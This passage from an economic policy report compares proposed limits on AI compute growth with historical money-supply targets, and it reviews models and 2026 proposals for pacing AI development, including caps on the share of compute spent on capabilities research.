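The strongest evidence in favour of money targets comes from West Germany, where the central bank, the Bundesbank, announced one every year from 1975 to 1998. Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues (2013), in *Opting Out of the Great Inflation*, set out how it calculated them:

money growth target = tolerated inflation + expected growth of potential output − expected change in velocity

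If the Bundesbank accepted 2% inflation and expected potential output to grow 2.5% and velocity to fall 0.5%, its target for money growth would be 5%. The bank recalculated the target each year. Its council had discussed Friedman's fixed growth rate in 1970 but rejected it because a fixed rate left no room for unforeseen events, according to a talk by the Bonn economist Manfred Neumann, published by the European Central Bank.

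The Bundesbank still missed its targets often. Beyer and colleagues' data include these years:

| Year | Money growth target | Actual money growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 8% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| 1981 | 4–7% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 1985 | 3–5% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 1986 | 3.5–5.5% | 7.7% | −0.2% |
| 1992 | 3.5–5.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 1998 | 3–6% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

Beyer and colleagues count the target as met in 13 of the 24 years, including 1981, when money growth fell slightly below the target range. Neumann counts such undershoots as misses.

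Money growth and inflation often moved in opposite directions within a year. In 1981 money grew slowly, but inflation was high after the second oil shock. In 1986 the dollar and import prices fell so far that German prices fell too, and the Bundesbank deliberately let money grow above its target range. The Bundesbank missed its target by the most in 1992. After reunification it had expanded the money stock by almost 15% to replace East Germany's currency, although East Germany's economy was less than a tenth the size of West Germany's. It then bought large amounts of foreign currency to support Europe's fixed exchange rates.

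Despite the misses, German prices rose less than American prices between 1974 and 1989, by 72% compared with 181%. Neumann argues that the targets helped because they made the Bundesbank explain itself. Each year it published its assumptions, reviewed them at midyear and gave reasons for any miss. Bankers, economists and journalists could judge whether a miss was justified, and could damage the bank's reputation if it wasn't.

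Germany's record shows that money targets are compatible with low inflation, but it is hard to say how much the targets contributed. *What Does the Bundesbank Target?* found that, for a given forecast of inflation, German policy responded very little to forecasts of money growth, and concluded that the bank really targeted inflation. Beyer and colleagues disagree, because an interest-rate rule derived from money targeting fits the bank's decisions well. Low inflation may also have resulted from the Bundesbank's independence from the government and from the public's strong opposition to inflation after two currency collapses.

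### When to control a quantity

A central bank can fix the money stock and let interest rates move, or fix interest rates and let the money stock move. William Poole, an economist at the Federal Reserve, worked out when each is better in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model* (1970). In Poole's model two equations describe the economy:

Y = a₀ + a₁r + u

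M = b₀ + b₁Y + b₂r + v

Here Y is national income, r the interest rate and M the stock of money. The first equation describes spending, which falls when interest rates rise, so a₁ is negative. The second describes how much money people want to hold, which rises with income and falls with interest rates. The terms u and v are unexpected changes in spending and in the demand for money. The bank wants to keep income as close as possible to a chosen level, but learns about income only after a delay.

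If the central bank fixes the interest rate, unexpected changes in the demand for money do no harm, because the bank supplies whatever people want to hold. But an unexpected change in spending has its full effect on income. If the bank fixes the money stock, extra spending pushes up interest rates, which dampens it. But a sudden rise in the demand for money also pushes up interest rates, which reduces income unnecessarily.

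Poole measures each policy by its expected squared error, the average squared distance between income and the chosen level. For a fixed interest rate this is σᵤ², the variance of the spending surprises. For a fixed money stock, if the two kinds of surprise are independent, it is:

(a₁²σᵥ² + b₂²σᵤ²) ÷ (a₁b₁ + b₂)²

Suppose a₁ and b₂ are both −1 and b₁ is 1. The error under a fixed money stock is then (σᵤ² + σᵥ²)/4, so fixing the money stock is better than fixing the interest rate as long as the variance of surprises in money demand is less than three times that of surprises in spending. The falls in velocity in the 1980s were large surprises in money demand, the case in which fixing the interest rate works better in Poole's model.

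Poole also showed that a combination of the two, in which the money supply responds to the interest rate according to a formula, is always at least as good as either. When the two simple policies tie in the example, the combination reduces the error by a quarter. But the bank has to know more about the economy to set the formula, and Poole warned that a combination based on intuition could be worse than either simple policy. He suggested that a bank with incomplete knowledge start from a fixed money stock and depart from it cautiously.

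### Adding up different kinds of money

Money targets caused trouble partly because they added unlike things together. £M3 counted a pound in a high-interest deposit the same as a pound in a current account, although people are more likely to spend the second. The Governor observed that any definition of money draws an arbitrary line across a range of assets, from cash to long-term securities.

The Bundesbank at first used a weighted measure of money, which counted currency in full but only 16.6% of current-account deposits, 12.4% of time deposits and 8.1% of savings deposits. The weights came from the reserves that banks had to hold in January 1974, and they gave currency about five times the importance it had in an unweighted total. In 1987 currency grew much faster than deposits, so the weighted measure exaggerated the growth of money, and the bank switched to an unweighted one the next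 year.

The economist William Barnett, not the MIRI researcher of the same surname, proposed a better-founded method in 1980. His Divisia index weights each kind of money by what people give up to hold it. Cash pays no interest, so its holders must value its convenience at least as much as the interest they could have earned elsewhere. A deposit that pays nearly the market rate costs little to hold and gets a small weight. The index grows by a weighted average of the growth rates:

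growth of the index = Σ (share of total holding cost × growth rate of each asset)

Suppose people hold £100 in cash and £400 in savings deposits. The best investment pays 10% a year, the deposits pay 8% and cash pays nothing. Holding the cash therefore costs £10 a year in lost interest, and holding the deposits costs £8 (2% of £400). The Divisia index weights each asset by its share of this £18 total, so cash gets 56% of the weight although it is only a fifth of the money held. If deposits grow 20% and cash stays the same, the simple sum rises 16% but the Divisia index rises only about 9%.

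A Divisia index would have made some of the growth in British broad money look less alarming. However, it needs prices that reflect how useful each asset is, and it does not make velocity constant. An index of AI compute could similarly weight each kind of operation by its contribution to capability, but compute has no equivalent of an interest rate from which to calculate those weights.

### Algorithmic efficiency in the place of velocity

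Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, as national income is the money supply multiplied by its velocity. A limit on physical compute works as intended only if algorithmic efficiency is predictable, just as a limit on money works only if velocity is predictable. The parallel with velocity is this report's inference, since the commenters on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* compared algorithmic progress with inflation.

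The estimate of threefold yearly gains in efficiency is in line with 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval of five to fourteen months implies yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues used a common scale for many benchmarks and found somewhat faster progress.

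In a rough analysis the same month, MIRI's Technical Governance Team suggested that the gain could be 16-fold to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with capabilities others had already reached. Such developers may well progress faster than the leaders, because they can copy methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. The slower rate is therefore more relevant to a limit on the frontier, and the faster one to a rule meant to keep a capability from spreading.

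The table shows what happens under different assumptions about efficiency if physical training compute grows 58% a year, the rate the 0.2 OOMs target would allow.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold | about 200-fold |
| 3-fold | about 4.75-fold | about 2,400-fold |
| 5.3-fold | 8.4-fold | about 41,000-fold |
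| 6-fold | 9.5-fold | about 78,000-fold |

In each of the last three rows, efficiency contributes more to the total than the growth that the rule controls. Uncertainty about efficiency is also far larger than any uncertainty central banks faced. A 4% annual fall in velocity was enough to discredit the British targets, and over five years that adds up to a drop of less than a fifth. If regulators expect efficiency to triple each year and it actually grows sixfold, effective compute after five years will be 32 times what they planned for.

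The errors are also opposite. Velocity fell in Britain, so fast money growth was less inflationary than it looked, while rising efficiency in AI would make a compute limit look stricter than it is.

A regulator could try to allow for efficiency in the way the Bundesbank allowed for velocity. If it wanted effective compute to double each year and expected efficiency to triple, it would have to cut the largest permitted run by a third every year, since 2 ÷ 3 is about 0.67. If efficiency instead rose sixfold in a year, effective compute would quadruple.

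The Bundesbank could correct such a mistake the following year because it had regular statistics on money, prices and output. An AI regulator would first need the compute figures that developers keep secret.

Poole's distinction partly applies to AI compute. A limit on compute contains surprises that come from investment, such as a developer suddenly raising enough money for a much larger training run, but it does not dampen those that come from better algorithms. The suggestion to limit compute and adjust the limit using a basket of benchmarks resembles Poole's combination policy. It has the same weakness, since regulators would have to know how benchmark scores relate to efficiency and to risk to set the formula.

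Goodhart's law applies less neatly to AI compute than to money targets. A scaling law for one training method is largely a technical fact, and a legal limit would not change it. But the looser tendency for the models with the most training compute to be the most capable could collapse. The more developers respond to a limit by improving their methods and data or by using longer reasoning, the less reliably training compute predicts capability.

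### Base drift

A growth target also needs a rule for what happens after someone exceeds it. In March 1981, after a year of rapid money growth, the British government set a new target range of 6 to 10% growth, measured from the actual level of the money stock (£M3) in February. This made the earlier excess part of the new starting point, an effect economists call *base drift*.

The effect would be larger for AI because the permitted growth rates are larger. Suppose a developer's largest run is 100 units and the rule allows growth of 58% a year. The limit in the first year is 158 units, but the developer does a run of 300. A fixed path would still allow 251 units in the second year, and would not reach 300 until about two years and five months after the start. A rule that only compared each year with the last would allow 475 units in the second year, and its limits would stay 89% above the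 fixed path in every later year if the developer then kept to the rule.

Nardo's fixed path avoids this. A law that capped each developer's annual growth at a set percentage would avoid it only if the regulator used the permitted level, not the actual one, as the base.

Base drift can be reasonable in monetary policy. If money has grown fast because people want to hold more of it, forcing the stock back to the old path would cause a needless recession. The Bundesbank also measured each year's target from the actual money stock at the end of the previous year, so it never had to reverse the excess of 1992. A compute regulator could make a similar case if an oversized run turned out to be harmless. But the developer would have most of the evidence about whether the run was harmless, and would gain the most from a higher limit.

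### Where the comparison fails

The Federal Reserve can add or withdraw bank reserves by buying and selling assets, while an AI regulator can only permit or forbid what private companies do with chips they have bought or rented. Even central banks had only indirect control over broad money, since private banks create most of it by lending. The Bundesbank influenced it mainly by changing interest rates. The nearest equivalent for compute would be a tax, which would also leave the quantity uncertain.

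A British control known as the "corset" is a closer precedent because, like a growth limit on AI developers, it restricted private companies directly. It penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate. Banks could arrange some lending in forms that did not count as deposits, and after Britain ended its exchange controls in 1979, customers could also do business abroad. The Governor said this quickly made the corset ineffective, and the government abolished it in 1980. A national limit on training runs would face a similar problem if developers could rent chips in another country.

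Money targets could influence private decisions, an advantage that a compute target might share. The Bundesbank wanted employers and unions to take its target into account when they negotiated wages, and a compute target could similarly influence how many chips companies ordered if they believed in it. They would believe in it only if governments kept to it most of the time. The Governor warned in 1986 that a target which needs frequent changes can undermine confidence instead.

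The most important difference is whether mistakes can be corrected. Inflation does damage, but it builds up over months, statisticians publish figures on it regularly, and a central bank can reverse course, so the Bundesbank could miss its target in 11 years out of 24 and still succeed. A compute regulator could also tolerate occasional misses if the concern is that society needs time to adapt to AI. But if the concern is that a single model could cause irreversible harm, the regulator can't wait to find out whether its estimate of efficiency gains was wrong. If it expected efficiency to triple each year but wanted to be safe against a sixfold yearly gain, it would have to set the limit for the first year at half the level it would otherwise choose, and the limit for the fifth year at about 3% of that level.

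## The economic argument for limiting the speed of AI

Nardo proposed the target of 0.2 OOMs a year without an official justification, but in 2023 also published an economic argument for slowing AI. It has five steps:

1. An economy can adapt to new technology only up to a certain rate, which Nardo calls the adaptive limit.
2. Progress beyond that rate generally brings no social or economic benefit.
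3. Progress beyond that rate brings significant risks and costs.
4. AI is already progressing faster than the limit.
5. AI progress should therefore slow down.

Nardo bases the limit on how slowly people and firms adjust. Prices stay fixed for a while, workers have contracts, a degree takes three to six years, and people change employers perhaps every five to ten years. A new tool delivers its full benefit only after firms have reorganised, competition has lowered prices and displaced workers have found other jobs. Nardo therefore estimates that society needs five to ten years to absorb ChatGPT.

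GPT-4 reached the public through Microsoft's Bing about three months after ChatGPT. By Nardo's reasoning, OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until sometime between 2028 and 2033 and the economy would have gained just as much. Nardo guessed that ChatGPT would eventually move about 10% of labour into different work and GPT-4 another 4%, and wanted those moves to take years to avoid mass unemployment.

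### Weak points in the argument

Slow adjustment doesn't by itself imply a maximum rate of progress, because firms that need eight years to absorb any new tool may still be able to absorb several at once. Commenters on Nardo's argument made a similar point. A company that takes up language models in 2024 will start with the best model available, GPT-4, without working through GPT-2 and GPT-3 first, so it will have wasted nothing on fitting its business around a weaker one. One commenter compared this to Europe and Japan, which rebuilt after the Second World War with more modern steel mills than America had.

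Another commenter disputed the claim that better models bring no benefit until the economy has adjusted, arguing that a stronger model could help programmers and researchers within a month. Someone replied that such users are a tiny minority and that most Americans would notice little for years. Both could be right, but if even a minority gains quickly, faster progress brings some benefit. It may still bring less benefit when people have had no time to adapt, and the case for slowing down then depends on whether the harm avoided outweighs the benefit lost.

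Nardo argues that the Industrial Revolution would have gone better if the first countries to industrialise had taken about twice as long. One commenter doubted that extra time would help with AI, because workers who lost farm jobs could move to factories and later to services, but would have nowhere to go once services were automated. Others noted that people had said much the same about steam engines. Nardo expected voters to choose redistribution if they needed it, as long as change was slow enough for elections to keep up. But another participant warned that people who lose their economic power may lose their political power too, and a slower pace would only postpone that.

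If OpenAI had withheld GPT-4 until 2033, other countries would have built something similar long before then. This is a strong objection to one company or country slowing down alone, but a much weaker one to a limit that all the leading countries accept.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would not produce the number 0.2. The target lets training runs grow 10-fold to 100-fold over five to ten years. For that to match the time Nardo thinks society needs, another shock like ChatGPT would have to require about that much extra compute, and Nardo doesn't show that it would.

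### How quickly firms are adopting AI

In late March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, 35.3% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI in some part of their business, according to Census Bureau figures in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). Smaller firms used it less. Among the large listed companies in the S&P 500 index, adoption was concentrated in technology. The paper estimates that 62% of technology companies had adopted AI in 2025 and that they made up 67% of adopters in the index. It found no mention of AI adoption for 18% of the companies in the index.

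These figures support Nardo's view that adjustment takes years, but they don't show that AI has exceeded a limit. Many firms may not have adopted AI because the models couldn't yet do their work reliably, in which case faster progress would lead them to adopt it sooner. The Census question also defines use broadly, since a firm counts as a user if a single department uses AI, however little its work has changed.

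### Waiting to find out whether a technology is harmful

Economists have a better-developed argument for gradual adoption, which is that society can use the time to learn about the dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should switch a sector when:

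αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is how soon it would tend to arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. δ is the damage from a disaster per unit of the new technology's quality, ρ is the planner's discount rate, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

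Every year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that AI could cause one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if possible, would take 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should therefore switch to AI first, and those where it would do the most harm should switch last.

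In the same example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows 3.8%. Faster progress delays full adoption because the damage grows along with the technology, and because a short delay sacrifices less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But the condition above implies that the first sectors should switch earlier with the faster technology, after 9 years instead of about 18, because it becomes clearly better sooner.

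Some of the delay in the example has nothing to do with danger, because the new technology begins no better than the old and, in the slower case, is only 27% better after 40 years. The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it can't be applied to an economy that AI makes grow by 10% a year. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology's output is worth, the result reverses, and faster progress justifies faster adoption.

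The model also assumes that society learns about the danger just by waiting. In practice people may have to use a technology to discover what is wrong with it, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify early trials in a few sectors.

Their argument supports a limit on use that loosens as evidence of safety builds up. A fixed ceiling would eventually be too strict, while a ceiling that rises by a set percentage each year would rise regardless of the evidence. They recommend taxes that differ between sectors, or a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt AI freely and makes high-risk ones wait. A limit on training compute can't distinguish between sectors, because the same model can be used to write advertisements or to help run a power station.

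The closest thing to a formal defence of a growth limit comes from Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model a regulator learns about a technology both by waiting and by scaling it up, and nobody can undo a step once a firm has taken it. The firm may know more than the regulator and be more willing to gamble. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from a cap for each date:

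ℓₜ ≤ ℓ̄ₜ

Here ℓₜ is the level the firm has reached at date t, and ℓ̄ₜ is the highest level allowed, which the regulator sets using everything it has learned by then. The regulator doesn't need to push the firm up to the cap, because a firm that stays below it is holding back in case of bad news, and in the model society benefits from that caution too.

Nardo's schedule has the same form but rises at its set rate regardless of discoveries. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap could stay unchanged for years after bad news and jump after good news, which makes it more like the Bundesbank's yearly revisions than a fixed growth rule. To set it, the regulator must work out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. That requires judging the gains and harms at every level, so the hardest part of the problem is left to the regulator. For research in which people learn by doing, *Robust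 Technology Regulation* (2024) combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments, which is closer to a stock limit.

### Faster growth and the total risk of catastrophe

Gradual adoption makes sense if mistakes are harmful but society survives them. Some economists instead study catastrophes that would end civilisation, for which the total risk over all future years is the important measure.

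Acemoglu and Lensman describe one such model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which AI raises growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In its simplest form, the choice is whether the gamble improves expected welfare:

(1 − p) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

How much extinction risk is worth accepting for AI-driven growth depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer. Suppose extinction counts as zero welfare and AI would otherwise raise consumption c from 1 to 100. If welfare is 5 + ln c, the gamble is worth taking up to a 48% chance of extinction. If welfare is 6 − 1/c, which also starts at 5 but can never exceed 6, the highest acceptable chance is about 17%, however rich AI makes everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that people with high risk aversion should tolerate very little extinction risk regardless of how much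 AI speeds up growth. This kind of model can help decide what level of AI is worth having, but it offers little guidance on how fast to reach it.

Speed is the subject of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They begin with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of long-term survival is e^(−X), where X adds up the risk over time:

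X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed at level A) dA

A is the level of technology. The faster society passes through a dangerous level, the less risk it runs there. Suppose the world will spend 20 years at a yearly risk of 0.5%, then 20 years at 2%, and will be safe afterwards. Then X is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts ten years, X halves and the chance of survival rises to 78%. In the second decade, the faster world faces four times the yearly risk of the slower one, so people living then might well think that speeding up had been a mistake.

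Stopping would be the worst choice in this model, because the yearly risk would stay the same and catastrophe would become almost certain over a long enough time. This conclusion depends on more advanced technology bringing safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves with time instead. The yearly risk is then the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, X, the yearly risk integrated over all time, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

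Nardo's adaptive limit is a claim that the world resembles this example because laws and institutions improve at their own pace, however fast AI moves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think a richer society would usually respond by spending more on safety. In their main model, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people don't give up for safety, and β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, a society whose technology doubles can halve x, which keeps its consumption the same and cuts its yearly risk in half. Risk can therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich. This argument assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger, which people worried about the pace of AI have reason to doubt.

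Developing a technology can also be dangerous, as when a laboratory creates a new virus. In slides on the same work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make this risk at any moment proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. With ζ = 1, speed does not directly change the total risk, since the same experiments happen sooner. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, because experiments are more dangerous when they happen together. According to an extract from the latest version in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate can then be finite, but it is still above zero if existing technology carries any risk. In that version's abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say the safest rate "may easily be high".

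This is evidence against a permanent ceiling on all technology, but much weaker evidence against a limit on AI. The basic result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back a dangerous technology while promoting a protective one may work better than changing the overall pace. A limit on AI compute would not slow vaccines or most other protective research, except by reducing any help they would have had from AI.

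For AI in particular, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines the two kinds of danger and adds safety research:

monthly risk = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

AI poses one risk from having a model of a given capability in use and another from each further advance in capability. Slowing AI development without learning more about safety prolongs the first risk and leaves the total of the second unchanged. Slowing down reduces overall risk only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time.

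Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the risk of losing control of AI at 75% if development continues at full speed and about 40% under strict safety rules. Gan treats those rules as a one-year pause at the start and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The 40% is therefore an input to Gan's formula. Under the formula, if safety research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, the same pause would reduce the risk only to about 57%. If safety research achieved nothing, the pause would slightly increase the risk.

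### When each advance takes more research

A growth limit also rests on some view of what drives progress. In semi-endogenous growth models, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

growth rate of A = c × Rᵃ ÷ Aᵇ

R is research effort, c is a constant, a is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and b is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays the same, technology, A, keeps improving but its growth rate falls. With b = 1, a technology that starts out growing 10% a year doubles in ten years and then takes another twenty to double again. Technology grows at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing, and in the long run A grows at a/b times the growth rate of R. With a = 1 and b = 3, research effort has to grow 6% a year to keep technology growing at 2%.

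If compute were the only research input, a fixed stock would gradually slow progress, while a cap on compute growth would set a steady long-run pace. In this model a growth limit does what Nardo wants, but it would have to cover all the compute developers use for research, whereas the 0.2 OOMs target covers only single training runs.

AI could also weaken the tendency for progress to slow, because better models can do more of the research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating research would, by itself, have an uncertain effect on growth. Growth could speed up if many AI systems can usefully do research in parallel, or stay bounded if some part of research can't be hurried.

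Gan's model includes this feedback and, unlike most of this literature, also includes compute. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it uses, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Given the same compute, the most capable AI in the scenario does research ten times as fast as the first model. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does, so Gan doesn't test a limit on its stock or its growth. The equations suggest that slower growth in compute would hold back capability research but not safety research, because safety research depends on its share of compute rather than the amount. This assumption favors a growth limit, and safety researchers who need large experiments would probably dispute it.

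### Does the economy follow compute?

The other models are about technology, adoption or "levels", none of which has a unit like FLOP. They can support a limit on compute only if compute determines what AI can do and AI's abilities determine how fast the economy changes. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability, and the link between ability and economic change may be weaker still.

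Jones points out in a 2026 article that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year (summarised in Conversable Economist 2026, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the article). A factor of 100 million in a little over fifty years is about 0.15 OOMs a year, not far below Nardo's target of 0.2. The economy evidently coped with that rate. Growth in computing power had so little effect on the overall growth rate that a much higher figure might have been just as manageable, so this history doesn't show that 0.2 is near the limit.

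Jones explains this with *weak links*, the tasks that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe output Y as a combination of many tasks:

Y = Z × (∫ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance, Z is general productivity, and σ is how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another. The table shows the effect on total output, assuming that σ = 0.5, all tasks are equally important, and workers stay in their current jobs.

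| Share of tasks that AI improves | Tasks improve 10-fold | Tasks improve 100-fold | No limit on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 100% | 10-fold | 100-fold | No limit |

When AI improves half the tasks, going from a 10-fold to a 100-fold improvement adds very little to output. In one of Jones's calculations, replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19%. The formula also gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

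The example also helps to settle the dispute over Nardo's second step. If half the tasks become free, output doubles at once. If the workers who did them then move into the remaining tasks, output doubles again, to four times the original level. Most of the gain therefore comes only after people have changed jobs, which is the slow adjustment Nardo describes.

Jones and Tonetti project that if AI continues historical patterns of automation, American growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060. They call the numbers preliminary, and they measured past automation partly by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. Growth in the model explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, so a regulator watching economic growth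 for signs of trouble might see little until late in the process.

Trammell and Korinek examine what happens once machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Output then no longer depends on the number of workers. Even if land and other natural resources still receive 5% of income, each percentage point of growth in technology eventually produces about 20 points of growth in output, compared with about 1.5 when capital receives a third of income and labour is fixed. The two papers differ mainly over whether any essential task will remain that only people can do. More compute may bring full automation closer, but the amount of compute doesn't determine whether such a task will remain.

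Weak links are a good reason to doubt that output will grow as fast as compute, but they don't make Nardo's worry about jobs unfounded. An economy that replaced all cognitive labour and grew by only 19% would have gained little for an enormous upheaval in employment. If that upheaval is the concern, the numbers to watch are how many people change occupations and how long they spend out of work. A limit on compute might slow those changes, but a regulator couldn't work out the right rate from any of these models.

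## Limits on the share of compute used to improve AI: the pacing proposals of 2026

Most of the rules so far limit how much compute developers have, or how much they put into one model. In 2026 several groups proposed limiting what developers use their compute for. Under such a rule, a company could buy as many chips as it liked but could use only a set share of them to make AI more capable. That share can stay the same while the stock of compute, its growth rate and its spread across developers all change.

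*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report summarised by Heim and colleagues, listed steering resources toward safe and beneficial uses as one of three ways to govern AI through compute. The idea became more urgent in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and it thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If better models make research faster, progress can accelerate even while compute grows at a constant rate.

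In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The following month, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggested what pacing might consist of in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Past that point, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the AI that already exists. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, were not sure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and wanted the government to prepare for pacing first.

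### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposed a much more specific plan. Each leading company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for all other work, including training new models. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since work done for customers could otherwise be used to train new models.

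The publication requirement is meant to spare the regulator from having to judge whether research counts as safety or capabilities work. This is difficult because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and the company knows far more about its research than an inspector does. If a company had to publish everything it did with the 25%, it would pay the full cost of any capabilities research it did there and share the results with its competitors.

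But companies might then keep their newest algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the system worked. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design.

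To estimate the effect, the AI Futures Project assumed that the rule would begin once AI could fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capabilities research would get the equivalent of 10% of the total. In the group's model, with a constant share, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models are more useful for safety research, so it wants regulators to measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares.

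The group would prefer a rule that limits risk itself, if regulators could make it work. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its operations lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might cap that chance at 1% a month. Three companies at the cap would together create a risk of about 40% over 17 months. Unlike a rule on compute shares, a cap on risk rewards a company for using slower but safer methods. However, the estimates depend on the assessors' judgement, so they are harder to check against records than compute shares are, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

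### A cap of 15% on capabilities research

In November the same group's website carried a simpler version. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a maximum share for capabilities research and development (R&D) and leave companies to divide up the rest. They illustrate it with a company that publishes its compute use before and after a slowdown:

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
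|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other use by customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The rule limits the combined share of the first two rows, which falls from 66% to 20%. The rule covers far more than a limit on single training runs would.

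Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. Like the August forecast, the estimate depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much research slows with less compute, and forecasters disagree about both.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A cut from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows three- to fourfold a year, as the world's stock and OpenAI's fleet have recently done, its research compute returns to the old level after 13 to 16 months. A fixed share therefore causes a single delay of that length but doesn't reduce the growth rate. To keep slowing progress, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit total compute as well.

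The effect on progress could be smaller or larger than the effect on compute. In Gan's model, where research speed depends on the square root of compute, the same cut would reduce speed by only about half. But if AI is about to speed up its own development, slower research now also means weaker AI research assistants later.

Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a longer-lasting regime, and they mention MIRI's international agreement as one candidate. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

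### Measuring what the compute was for

A regulator needs much more information to enforce a cap on capabilities research than a limit on a training run, because it has to know everything a company did with its chips and why. Larsen and Dean set out a procedure on the proposal's website, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

First, the company logs every job in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started, so that an auditor can trace a chain of automated work back to its origin. For a job that runs a finished model, the log shows which model ran, how much text it processed and whether its output is used in training.

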